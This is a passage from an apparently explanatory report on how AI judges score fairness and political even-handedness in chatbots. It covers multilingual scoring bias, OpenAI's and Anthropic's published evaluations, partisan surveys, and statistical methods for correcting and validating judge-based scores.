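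On a scale from 1 to 5, the language models' average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. For two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the gap was 0.55 to 1.28 points. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, most clearly from the reward models. Poor translation probably doesn't explain this, because it should lower scores in those languages.

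Zhou and colleagues found that the reward models scored text more generously in languages where they were less certain about it, but uncertainty did not explain the whole difference. The evaluators largely favoured the same languages, though by different amounts. Correlations between their average scores by language were moderate at most, and some were near zero.

The usual test of such evaluators checks whether they give the better of two answers a higher score. It cannot detect this bias because both answers are in the same language, so a bonus for Hindi raises both scores equally. When one pass mark applied to every language, evaluators that scored the better answer higher more than 90 per cent of the time still accepted shares of answers that differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

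Subtracting a fixed amount for each language removed, on average, only 61 per cent of the gap in acceptance rates. The bonus therefore varies between answers in the same language, and the spread of scores also differs between languages.

A moderation system that is lenient towards one language can appear to treat it fairly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, flagged 26 per cent of harmless but suspicious-looking sentences in English and 20 per cent in Hindi written in Latin script. Hindi had the lowest false-alarm rate of the eleven languages, so by that measure alone it was treated best. But the system missed 77 per cent of implicit hate in Hindi, compared with 9 per cent in English.

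Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems. Qwen3Guard is designed to screen conversations with chatbots, so its error rates may differ on that task. Sabadin and colleagues also warn that comparing the best and worst languages exaggerates differences. If ten languages had 100 test sentences each and the same true error rate of 10 per cent, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst.

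### Do rankings of models survive?

One defence of an imperfect judge is that evaluators mostly want to compare chatbots. If the judge is too harsh on all of them, the ranking may still be right. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show when this defence works. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two chatbots, the flagged-share formula gives

difference in flagged shares = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true shares

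If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.85, its errors multiply the true gap between two chatbots by 0.75. For chatbots whose replies are unfair 10 and 20 per cent of the time, the judge would flag 22.5 and 30 per cent of replies, respectively. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, and the second chatbot no longer looks twice as unfair as the first. Given enough replies, the judge still ranks the chatbots correctly as long as it flags unfair replies more often than fair ones. On a numerical scale, an error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the gap between groups.

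The multiplier can be so small that a real difference nearly disappears. At Qwen3Guard-8B's error rates, it is 0.65 for English but only 0.03 for Hindi in Latin script. A true ten-point difference between two chatbots would appear as 6.5 points in English and 0.3 points in Latin-script Hindi, and detecting the 0.3-point difference would require a very large sample.

An error that is identical for every chatbot can still reverse a fairness ranking, because the fairest chatbot is the one whose score gap between groups is closest to zero. Suppose a judge scores every Hindi answer half a point too high. Chatbot X answers equally well in Hindi and French, while chatbot Y's answers are half a point worse in Hindi. The judge's scores show a half-point gap for X and no gap for Y, so an evaluator would wrongly choose Y as the fairer chatbot.

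The formula also fails when the judge's error rates differ between chatbots. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this and mention judges' preference for related models as one cause. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports an example using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero, so the judges agreed on a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

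Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. For the judge Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them made the estimates worse, putting them 33 and 22 points in the wrong direction.

Close comparisons can give the wrong result even when the judge's error rates look similar. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but both judges put Gemma 3 about 4 to 5 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring errors separately for each combination of judge and model. A fairness comparison would also require measuring them separately for each group.

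## What did agreement establish in two developers' fairness evaluations?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a fairness evaluation scored by a language model, and each used agreement to check its model's scoring. OpenAI compared its model's scores with people's, separately for gender and for three racial comparisons. Anthropic compared its model's scores with those of other models and also reported how often people agreed with one another.

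### OpenAI: one request under different names

ChatGPT often knows a user's name, for example because it saved the name from an earlier chat. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the name changes the answer. The researchers replayed users' opening messages to six OpenAI models under different names and had GPT-4o compare the replies.

One message asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Many human raters saw a harmful stereotype in giving the education projects to a woman and the engineering projects to a man. But a chatbot's replies vary at random, so such a pair can turn up even if the name makes no difference. If half of the replies to each name are about education, a quarter of all pairs will fit the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou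 and colleagues therefore subtract one from the other:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

Let a be the share of replies to women that are about education, and b the same share for men. The net rate is then a(1 − b) − b(1 − a), which simplifies to a − b. It is 0 when names make no difference, and 40 percentage points when a is 50 per cent and b is 10 per cent.

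The subtraction also removes some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge reads a share s of the stereotyped pairs correctly and a share w backwards, and wrongly flags harmless pairs equally often in each direction. The false alarms cancel, which leaves

measured net rate = (s − w) × true net rate

GPT-4o found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one case in 1,000 on average. At that rate, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless pair in 1,000 would produce about as many false flags as correct ones.

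### How well GPT-4o matched people

For each comparison, the researchers chose about 50 pairs of replies and had 40 people rate each pair, half from each of the two groups. They compared the average human rating with the judge's score using correlation and sign agreement, which is the share of pairs on which the rating and the score leaned in the same direction. The table gives both measures for GPT-4o and for two models from other companies.

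| Judge | Gender | Asian–White | Black–White | Hispanic–White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86, 90% | 0.75, 68% | 0.67, 74% | 0.34, 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82, 87% | 0.77, 68% | 0.66, 46% | 0.69, 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85, 88% | 0.77, 62% | 0.59, 44% | 0.34, 42% |

The gender figures are good evidence that GPT-4o identifies harmful gender stereotypes in much the same places as these raters. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, reports agreement of more than 90 per cent. Sign agreement measures only direction, though, so a slight lean towards seeing a stereotype among the raters counts as a match with a near-certain rating from GPT-4o. The researchers also favoured short prompts and replies to save the raters' time, whereas GPT-4o found stereotypes most often in long, open-ended replies such as stories. The human check therefore provides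 the least evidence about the texts that contribute most to the score.

On the Hispanic–White pairs, GPT-4o's scores leaned in the same direction as people's about 21 times out of 50, no better than chance. Its correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.56.

Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the same pairs, so noisy human ratings can't fully explain GPT-4o's weak agreement with people. Sampling error aside, the ratings must contain a consistent signal that GPT-4o largely missed. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other model families did not agree with people substantially better, which is fair for the four comparisons together but not for this one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same weak figures as GPT-4o, so adding a judge from another company might not have helped an evaluator.

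### A contradiction found without labels

In earlier versions of the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4o which reply had gone to which group. GPT-4o then called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When the researchers swapped the groups, it often called the result harmful too. If suggesting education projects to the woman and engineering projects to the man fits a stereotype, the reverse goes against it, so at least one of the two verdicts was wrong.

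Rewording the prompt did not help. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the groups and asking which reply a chatbot would stereotypically give to whom. They also had to replace users' names in the replies with a placeholder, because a visible name brought the oversensitivity back.

Agreement would have been a poor way to find this fault, because two judges that flag nearly every difference agree on nearly every pair. The swap test revealed the fault with only one judge and no correct labels. A judge that always reads stereotypes backwards would also pass the swap test, but the comparison with people would catch that error for gender.

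### Are racial stereotypes rarer than gender stereotypes?

GPT-4o's labels gave lower rates of harmful racial stereotypes than of gender stereotypes. The formula above shows how labelling errors could produce this difference. Suppose the true net rate is 0.10 per cent for both. If GPT-4o labels 80 per cent of gender stereotypes correctly and 5 per cent backwards, the measured rate is 0.075 per cent. If it labels 50 per cent of racial stereotypes correctly and 20 per cent backwards, the measured rate is 0.03 per cent. If it labelled as many backwards as correctly, the measured rate would be zero, whatever the true rate.

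Eloundou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be more sensitive than the raters to some attributes, or may have more knowledge. If it flags racial stereotypes too readily, their true rate could instead be even lower than reported. If it detects stereotypes that the raters don't know, its ratings may be right and the human average wrong. But an evaluator who relies on human agreement to support the gender ratings needs further evidence before discounting human disagreement about race.

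The paper expresses less confidence in the racial figures and says that readers should take the comparison with "a grain of salt". OpenAI's public summary also mentions the lower agreement on race and calls for further work, but it doesn't say that the lower agreement undermines the comparison. An evaluator can't conclude from these figures that the race a name suggests affects ChatGPT less than the gender it suggests.

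Comparisons within gender are better supported. The researchers found that models had about a fifth as many harmful gender stereotypes after the last stage of training as before it. If s and w are the same for both versions, they cancel out of this ratio. GPT-4o also judged that replies to women used slightly simpler language than replies to men, but its ratings of simplicity correlated only weakly with people's, whereas its ratings of gender stereotypes matched people's well.

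OpenAI has since made the stereotype measure part of its standard evaluations, which inform its decisions about releasing models.

### Anthropic: one request from two political sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a chatbot helps opposing political sides equally well. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing positions, such as asking for a persuasive essay for each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both replies and decides whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if Claude gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

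The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal.

To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had two other models grade the replies to 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94 per cent. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic's repository for the test, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, also reports Cohen's kappa for agreement with Sonnet 4.5, which was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.1.

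With the percentage O and the kappa, a reader can work out E, the agreement expected by chance:

E = (O − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.82

Chance alone would thus produce 82 per cent agreement, because both graders call most pairs even-handed. If both flag the same share p as uneven, E is also p² + (1 − p)², which makes p about 10 per cent. That fits the published scores, which leave an average of 10.5 per cent of pairs uneven across the six chatbots. Since the graders disagree on 8 per cent of pairs, each must flag about 4 per cent that the other passes. For 1,000 pairs, the counts are roughly:

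| | GPT-5: uneven | GPT-5: even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: uneven | 59 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: even-handed | 40 | 861 |

When one grader flags a pair as uneven, the other agrees only about 60 per cent of the time. The same calculation for Opus 4.1 gives about 80 per cent. Overall agreement differs only slightly, at 92 and 94 per cent, but agreement on the pairs that lower a chatbot's score differs widely. The 60 and 80 per cent figures are estimates, and the two comparisons may have used different pairs or cut-offs, since the Opus figures imply a higher flag rate of about 15 per cent.

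Anthropic acknowledges in the repository that the even-handed label dominates, and argues that agreement between people is a better benchmark than any absolute value. The benchmark is fair only if the people rated a similar mix of pairs. If they flagged 10 per cent as uneven, their 85 per cent agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.17, far below the models' 0.55. If they flagged half, it would mean a kappa of 0.70, above the models'. Anthropic reports no kappa for its human graders. It also doesn't compare Claude's verdicts with people's, so the 85 per cent measures how consistent people are with each other but not whether they agree with Claude.

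### The dispute over Llama 4

GPT-5 and Claude differed most in grading Llama 4. Anthropic staff read the replies, and an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Such a reply might only remark that the issue is complex. GPT-5 also passed pairs in which both sides got help but one got a clearly stronger argument. Claude marked both kinds of pair as uneven.

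Anthropic concludes that the graders may weight parts of the rubric differently. The wording allows this. In the multilingual version of the prompt printed by Amayuelas and colleagues, whose study appears below, replies may differ in content as long as the chatbot helps both sides or neither, but the judge should also consider evidence and persuasiveness. A judge that emphasises the first instruction will pass an essay paired with a weaker one, while a judge that emphasises the second will not.

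Llama 4's score of 66 per cent therefore depends partly on how "even-handed" is defined. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to Anthropic's stated aim, which includes equal depth and quality of analysis. That argument rests on the definition, and the percentage of pairs on which the graders agree neither supports nor weakens it.

Anthropic also correlated the overall scores that different graders gave to the chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness scores correlated at more than 0.99 with those of Opus 4.1 and at 0.86 with those of GPT-5. Its correlations with GPT-5 were 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on the grader.

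With only six chatbots, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.98. The correlation also depends largely on one chatbot, Llama 4, which scored far below the rest. If a second grader gave Llama 4 the same 66 per cent but reversed the scores of the other five, the correlation would still be 0.90. The correlation is therefore evidence that both graders scored Llama 4 low, but it is hardly any evidence that they agreed on the order of the others.

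Anthropic also lowered Claude's cut-off for opposing views from 0.5 to 0.1 to bring its labels closer to GPT-5's. This is a reasonable way to put two graders on one scale, but the resulting agreement is weaker evidence than agreement without the adjustment. Anthropic did not make this change for the even-handedness figures.

### Is it good for a judge to be more consistent than people?

Anthropic notes that the models were substantially more consistent than the human graders. This consistency helps a developer compare this year's chatbot with last year's, since random differences between graders could hide a small change.

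A grader's consistency is less clearly an advantage when human raters disagree for political reasons. A supporter and an opponent of gun control may read the same two essays carefully and disagree about which is more persuasive. A grader that always gives the same answer does not settle their dispute, and its answer may reflect one side's view. Agreement between Claude and GPT-5 does not show that their shared answer is right either, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

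Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. The test examines one reply to one short prompt, concentrates on the United States and gives every topic equal weight, however much it matters to voters. Other graders might give other scores, and a stricter list of requirements would make fewer chatbots pass. Claude ranked two competitors above both Claude models, and Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions for others to check. Both facts count against the suspicion that Claude simply favours itself.

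### What happened when others used the test

Anthropic evaluates its models for political even-handedness before each launch. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that three outside organisations are helping with a broader review of how Anthropic's models handle political conversations and free expression.

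*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a study of a training method, used the same 1,350 pairs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader and training examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper warns that some of the measured improvement may come from the grader's preference for text in the style of a related model, and treats its results as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) applied the rubric to 11 models in 16 languages and tried three judges on the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 per cent of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2 per cent so. The two judges' kappa was 0.28, although these figures imply that they agreed on about 88 per cent of the pairs.

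The researchers then read 12 of the 258 pairs that Gemini had marked as favouring one side and GPT-5.4-mini had passed, and found that Gemini had applied the rubric as intended in 11. GPT-5.4-mini had accepted any substantial reply as help, even if the reply listed the requested arguments only to rebut them. GPT-5 had made a similar allowance for Llama 4. The sample is small and the researchers did the checking themselves, but by reading the disputed pairs they found a cause of the disagreement that they could not have learned from kappa alone.

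Choosing judges by agreement would have selected GPT-5.4-mini and Cohere's Command-A, which had the highest kappa (0.61), but Amayuelas and colleagues rejected both. Command-A rated its own replies 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did, and it apparently applied the refusal scale in reverse. All three judges agreed on which topics had the most uneven pairs and which side those pairs favoured, so those findings are more reliable than any overall percentage.

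Changing what is measured can matter even more than changing the judge. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran Anthropic's test and also scored whether chatbots use the same tone and framing for matched subjects, such as Islam and Christianity.

| Chatbot | Anthropic's test | Consistency of tone and framing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
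| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

The columns use different scales. Anthropic's test counts pairs that pass, while the framing measure averages a three-point score from a judge with a list of 38 manipulation techniques. The facts may also justify treating some of the matched subjects differently, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. Still, a chatbot can help both sides while describing them in very different terms, and agreement between two graders that it helped both is not evidence of how it described them.

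### Asking partisans instead

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used members of the public as raters. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

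Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, for 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in those of seven.

This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar models, because the raters are probably biased in opposite directions. If Democrats tend to regard their own side's views as neutral, they should miss a slant to the left. They usually saw it anyway, which partisanship alone can't explain. The two groups may still share other assumptions, such as an American idea of where the political centre lies.

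The survey also measures something different from Anthropic's test. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that respondents in a later round, in summer 2025, rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, but Grok 4 scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because Anthropic mostly tested requests for help with a stated position, whereas the survey used open questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A chatbot may argue both sides equally well on request and still lean one way when a user asks an open question.

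Hall criticises developers for letting their own models judge political bias. Hall argues that a model may not notice a bias it shares, that models' grades often differ from Americans' perceptions, and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that mark their own work. The second point is evidence against a judge only if perceived slant is the construct. Hall also accepts that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so the survey supplies a relevant panel rather than an answer key. (Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta, a developer of rival models, on matters unrelated to the research.)

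Perceptions are a limited standard because an answer can seem neutral and be false, or seem slanted because the evidence favours one side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models appeared biased because they kept to the facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reduced this problem by choosing topics on which people mostly disagree about values, but it is unclear how well their method would work on factual questions. Hall told Harrison that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly, and that AI models can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to replace them.

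## What evidence can show that a fairness score is correct?

Evidence that a fairness score is correct has to come from outside the ratings under test. An evaluator can write texts whose correct label they already know, collect labels they trust more than the judge's, or check whether the score relates to other measurements as it should. A hypothetical case can illustrate all three methods. A judge reads 10,000 pieces of career advice that a chatbot gave, half to women and half to men, and flags 12 per cent as reinforcing a gender stereotype.

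### Texts with a known answer

If the evaluator writes a stereotype into a reply, they don't need a rater to find out whether it contains one. A small test could start with 200 plain, even-handed replies. The evaluator makes a version of each for a woman and for a man, changing only the name and pronouns. They then add an open insult about the user's sex to a copy of each version, and a coded stereotype to another copy. Suppose the judge flags these shares:

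| 200 texts per cell | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 9% | 3% |
| Open insult added | 97% | 98% |
| Coded stereotype added | 45% | 80% |

Every flag in the first row is a false alarm, and the judge raises three times as many on advice to women. With 200 texts per cell, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points. In the last row, the judge misses more than half of the coded stereotypes about women. In the real replies, false alarms will therefore raise the flagged share for women and misses will lower it. The net effect depends on how common coded stereotypes are.

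The rows with added stereotypes are essential because a judge that calls every text fair would pass a test made only of swapped names, since it treats women and men identically. An advantage of swapped pairs, and of the translated answers in 23 languages, is that the evaluator doesn't need to know the correct score.

The main weaknesses of this kind of test are that it includes only stereotypes its author thought of and that its results may not carry over to real replies. The figures above imply that the judge detects 92 per cent of real stereotypes about women if a tenth of them are coded, but only 50 per cent if nine tenths are. A swap can also change what good advice is, for example when it makes the person asking about prostate screening a woman.

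Evaluators can test the chatbot as well as the judge by swapping names, but a chatbot's replies vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects several replies for each group. It splits each reply into separate claims and measures how many of them another reply supports. It then tests whether replies to different groups are less alike than replies within a group. Ten replies per group give 100 comparisons between groups and 90 within them.

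The comparison within groups shows how much variation to expect when the group makes no difference. However, the method's t-test treats the 190 comparisons as independent when they come from only 20 replies, so it may produce too many false positives. Shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the result each time would be safer. Even then, a significant difference shows only that the advice differs, and the evaluator still has to argue that the difference is unfair.

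### Contradictions that reveal an error

An evaluator can also find errors without knowing any correct label, by checking whether the judge's answers contradict each other. In OpenAI's swap test, for example, GPT-4o called both a pair of replies and its reverse harmful. Similarly, if a judge rates reply A more stereotyped than B, B more than C, and C more than A, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

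The check that Gorbett and colleagues built from pairs of opposite claims also relies on contradictions, so it misses shared errors that are consistent. In their experiments, it could prove 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in models' text answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes". A judge trained to be consistent would produce fewer contradictions, even if it made just as many mistakes. The check therefore gives good grounds for rejecting a judge with a high rate of contradictions, but only weak grounds for trusting one with a low rate.

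### Correcting a score with trusted labels

Tests on constructed texts can't show how often the judge errs on the chatbot's real replies. For that, the evaluator needs trusted labels for some of them, for example from careful specialists. Suppose that specialists label 500 replies chosen at random, and that their labels are correct:

| | Specialists: stereotype | Specialists: none |
|---|---|---|
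| Judge flags | 38 | 22 |
| Judge passes | 16 | 424 |

The judge caught 38 of 54 stereotyped replies, a sensitivity of about 0.7, and passed 424 of 446 others, a specificity of about 0.95. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the earlier formula for the flagged share to find the true share, which gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

corrected share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

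For the career advice, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 / 0.65, which is about 10.8 per cent. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if every reply were fair. The judge's errors shrink a true difference by multiplying it by the denominator, so dividing by the denominator restores the full difference.

The result is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. The corrected share would be 3.3 per cent if the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, and 14.7 per cent if it were 0.98. An evaluator who estimated the specificity from only 100 fair replies could easily be off by that much. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates, and an adaptive way of building the labelled set that narrows the interval.

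*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels more directly. As *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) explains, the trusted labels measure how far the predictions distort an estimate, and the method then adjusts for the distortion. For a simple share,

corrected share = judge's share on the unlabelled replies + average of (trusted label − judge's label) on the labelled replies

with 1 for a stereotype and 0 for none. The specialists found 54 stereotyped replies and the judge flagged 60, so the average difference is −6/500, or −1.2 points. Adding this negative figure to 12 per cent again gives 10.8 per cent. The method also works for numerical scores, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula needs yes-or-no labels.

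If the judge is poor, the adjustment can add more noise than the judge's extra labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the judge's predictions. When the predictions are unrelated to the truth, their weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the average of the trusted labels alone.

### Correcting each group separately

A fairness comparison needs separate error rates for each group, because correcting with pooled rates can widen a false gap. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of the replies were unfair in both groups, but the judge flagged 13.5 per cent for group A and 22.5 per cent for group B. Its sensitivity was 0.9 for both groups, and its specificity was 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B. With those separate rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula returns 10 per cent for each group. With the pooled specificity of 0.90, it returns 4.4 per cent for A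 and 15.6 per cent for B, so the false gap grows from 9 percentage points to more than 11.

The comparison of two chatbots on biology questions went wrong in the same way. The better chatbot was 4.8 points ahead, but correcting the scores with shared error rates put it up to 33 points behind. Fiedler also tried separate corrections for each chatbot. For the judge Mistral Large, the Rogan–Gladen formula with separate error rates gave a 95 per cent interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which chatbot was better. PPI++ put the better chatbot ahead, but its estimates of the difference were about 14 and 15 points, roughly three times too large. On mathematics questions, where the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference.

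Fiedler advises checking sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model before correcting anything, and distrusting every estimate when that figure is close to zero. Checking it for each group too requires many labels when unfairness is rare. If 5 per cent of replies are unfair, a random sample of 500 labelled replies includes only about 25 unfair ones, or about 12 in each of two groups.

### How many labels a judge can save

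*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting the judge's labels can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited labels from the judge.

The proof starts from the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. If that correlation is r, the judge's labels can multiply the value of the trusted labels by at most

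1 / (1 − r²)

For the career advice, r is about 0.62 and the factor is about 1.6. The 500 trusted labels could give at most the precision of 820, which would narrow the margin of error from about 2.7 points to 2.1. Dorner and colleagues show that r² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, so the factor cannot exceed two.

The theorem covers safety tests, in which a model's "accuracy" is the share of its replies that are safe. For fairness, it would be the share that are fair. The limit therefore applies whenever the judge labels at least half of the replies correctly but mislabels at least as many as are unfair. If 95 per cent of a chatbot's replies are fair, a judge that labels 92 per cent of the replies correctly can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. This is because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rate from the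 trusted labels alone, which is about as hard as counting the unfair replies directly when errors are as common as unfair replies.

A more accurate judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the limit rises to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the theory allows on a multiple-choice test and a set of chatbot comparisons, with factors above two only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

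A high agreement rate guarantees little, even when it is agreement with the truth. Suppose that 10 per cent of replies are unfair in each of two groups, and that the judge is right about 90 per cent of the replies in each. It might miss every unfair reply in one group and report 0 per cent. In the other, it might catch them all but also flag one ninth of the fair replies, and report 20 per cent. Only labels for each group can rule out such a false difference.

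### Correction towards the panel

All of these methods treat the trusted labels as the truth, so they move the score towards the reference panel's view. Suppose 20 per cent of the advice to one group is unfair and the judge correctly flags all of it, but the panel labels only 10 per cent unfair because the other half uses coded language it doesn't recognise. Prediction-powered inference would treat the ten-point difference as the judge's error and lower the estimate from the correct 20 per cent to 10 per cent, as would the Rogan–Gladen formula. More labels from the same panel would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

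The correction is therefore only as well supported as the panel's labels. An evaluator can gather evidence for those labels by having the panel rate the constructed texts too. If the panel misses the coded stereotypes planted in them, it shouldn't supply the trusted labels for real texts. Dorner and colleagues make the related point that a majority vote of crowdworkers may itself need correcting against better labels.

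### Four kinds of validity

Trusted labels show whether the judge applies a definition of unfairness correctly, but not whether the definition is a good one or the score useful. Jacobs and Wallach brought a framework for those questions from the social sciences to research on fairness. It breaks validity into several parts, four of which lend themselves most readily to checks on the career-advice score:

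| Kind of validity | What to check |
|---|---|
| Content | The rubric covers everything that counts as a gender stereotype in career advice |
| Convergent | Chatbots that do badly on the score also do badly on a different measure of gender stereotypes |
| Discriminant | The score doesn't mainly follow something else, such as politeness or length |
| Predictive | The score predicts an outcome that matters, such as which jobs users apply for |

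**Content validity** rests mostly on argument. Truong and colleagues suggest defining three things before measuring unfairness: the harm or benefit at stake, the *morally arbitrary* factors that should not affect who receives it, and the *morally decisive* factors that can justify a difference. For career advice, the harm might be narrower or worse-paid suggestions. The user's sex is morally arbitrary, while their qualifications and stated interests are morally decisive. A rubric that covers only insults would lack content validity, because polite advice can still steer women towards lower salaries than equally qualified men.

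**Discriminant validity** means that a test doesn't measure something other than what it is meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression questionnaire, which shouldn't really be measuring anxiety. Model judges can fail badly on this criterion. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues had four models compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria correlated at more than 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a good answer is often both correct and complete, but a more complete answer is usually less concise.

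The overall verdicts didn't follow the criteria closely either. The scores on the five criteria left 26 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first. Part of this may be random inconsistency. The study covers one benchmark of general chatbot quality, so fairness rubrics may do better or worse. An evaluator could test a fairness rubric by giving the judge rude advice that treats women and men alike and courteous advice that doesn't. If the judge flags the rude advice as unfair more often, the score partly measures tone.

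### Do different bias measures agree?

Testing convergent validity requires a second measure that works differently from the first. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models by three methods, using the same nationalities in each. The first was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions on which a model's answers can reveal a stereotype. In the second, Llama 3.1 70B judged replies to loaded questions such as why men are "so bad with kids". The third measured how much the positivity of a model's text changed with the group it mentioned.

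The rankings differed widely. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second according to the judge and third on positivity. For gender, Flan-T5-XL came first according to the judge and last on positivity.

Some of the examples suggest why. One BBQ question describes a British friend who was rude to the guests at a party, and asks who is a rude guest. The expected answer is the British friend, but Llama 3.1 8B said the question was not answerable and lost the point, although the other methods may reward such caution. The judge also gave some odd scores. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL replied "They are competitive" and got 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. A longer Llama answer that pointed to social and cultural causes got 5, which counted as biased.

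Five models are too few to show how much the methods' rankings differ in general, and the researchers report no margins of error for the ranks. Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the models under test, so it judged its own replies. Still, an evaluator can't assume a model that does well on one bias measure will do well on another. The differences in ranking don't show which method is wrong, and the methods may all be measuring different things.

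### Does the score predict who loses out?

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested the predictive validity of bias metrics. They had ten open models score résumés for four jobs, with names suggesting different races and genders, and simulated selecting the highest-scoring candidates. They then checked how well the metrics predicted the *allocation gap*, the difference between the share of a group's candidates selected and the share of white men selected. They repeated the test with essays by native speakers and learners of English.

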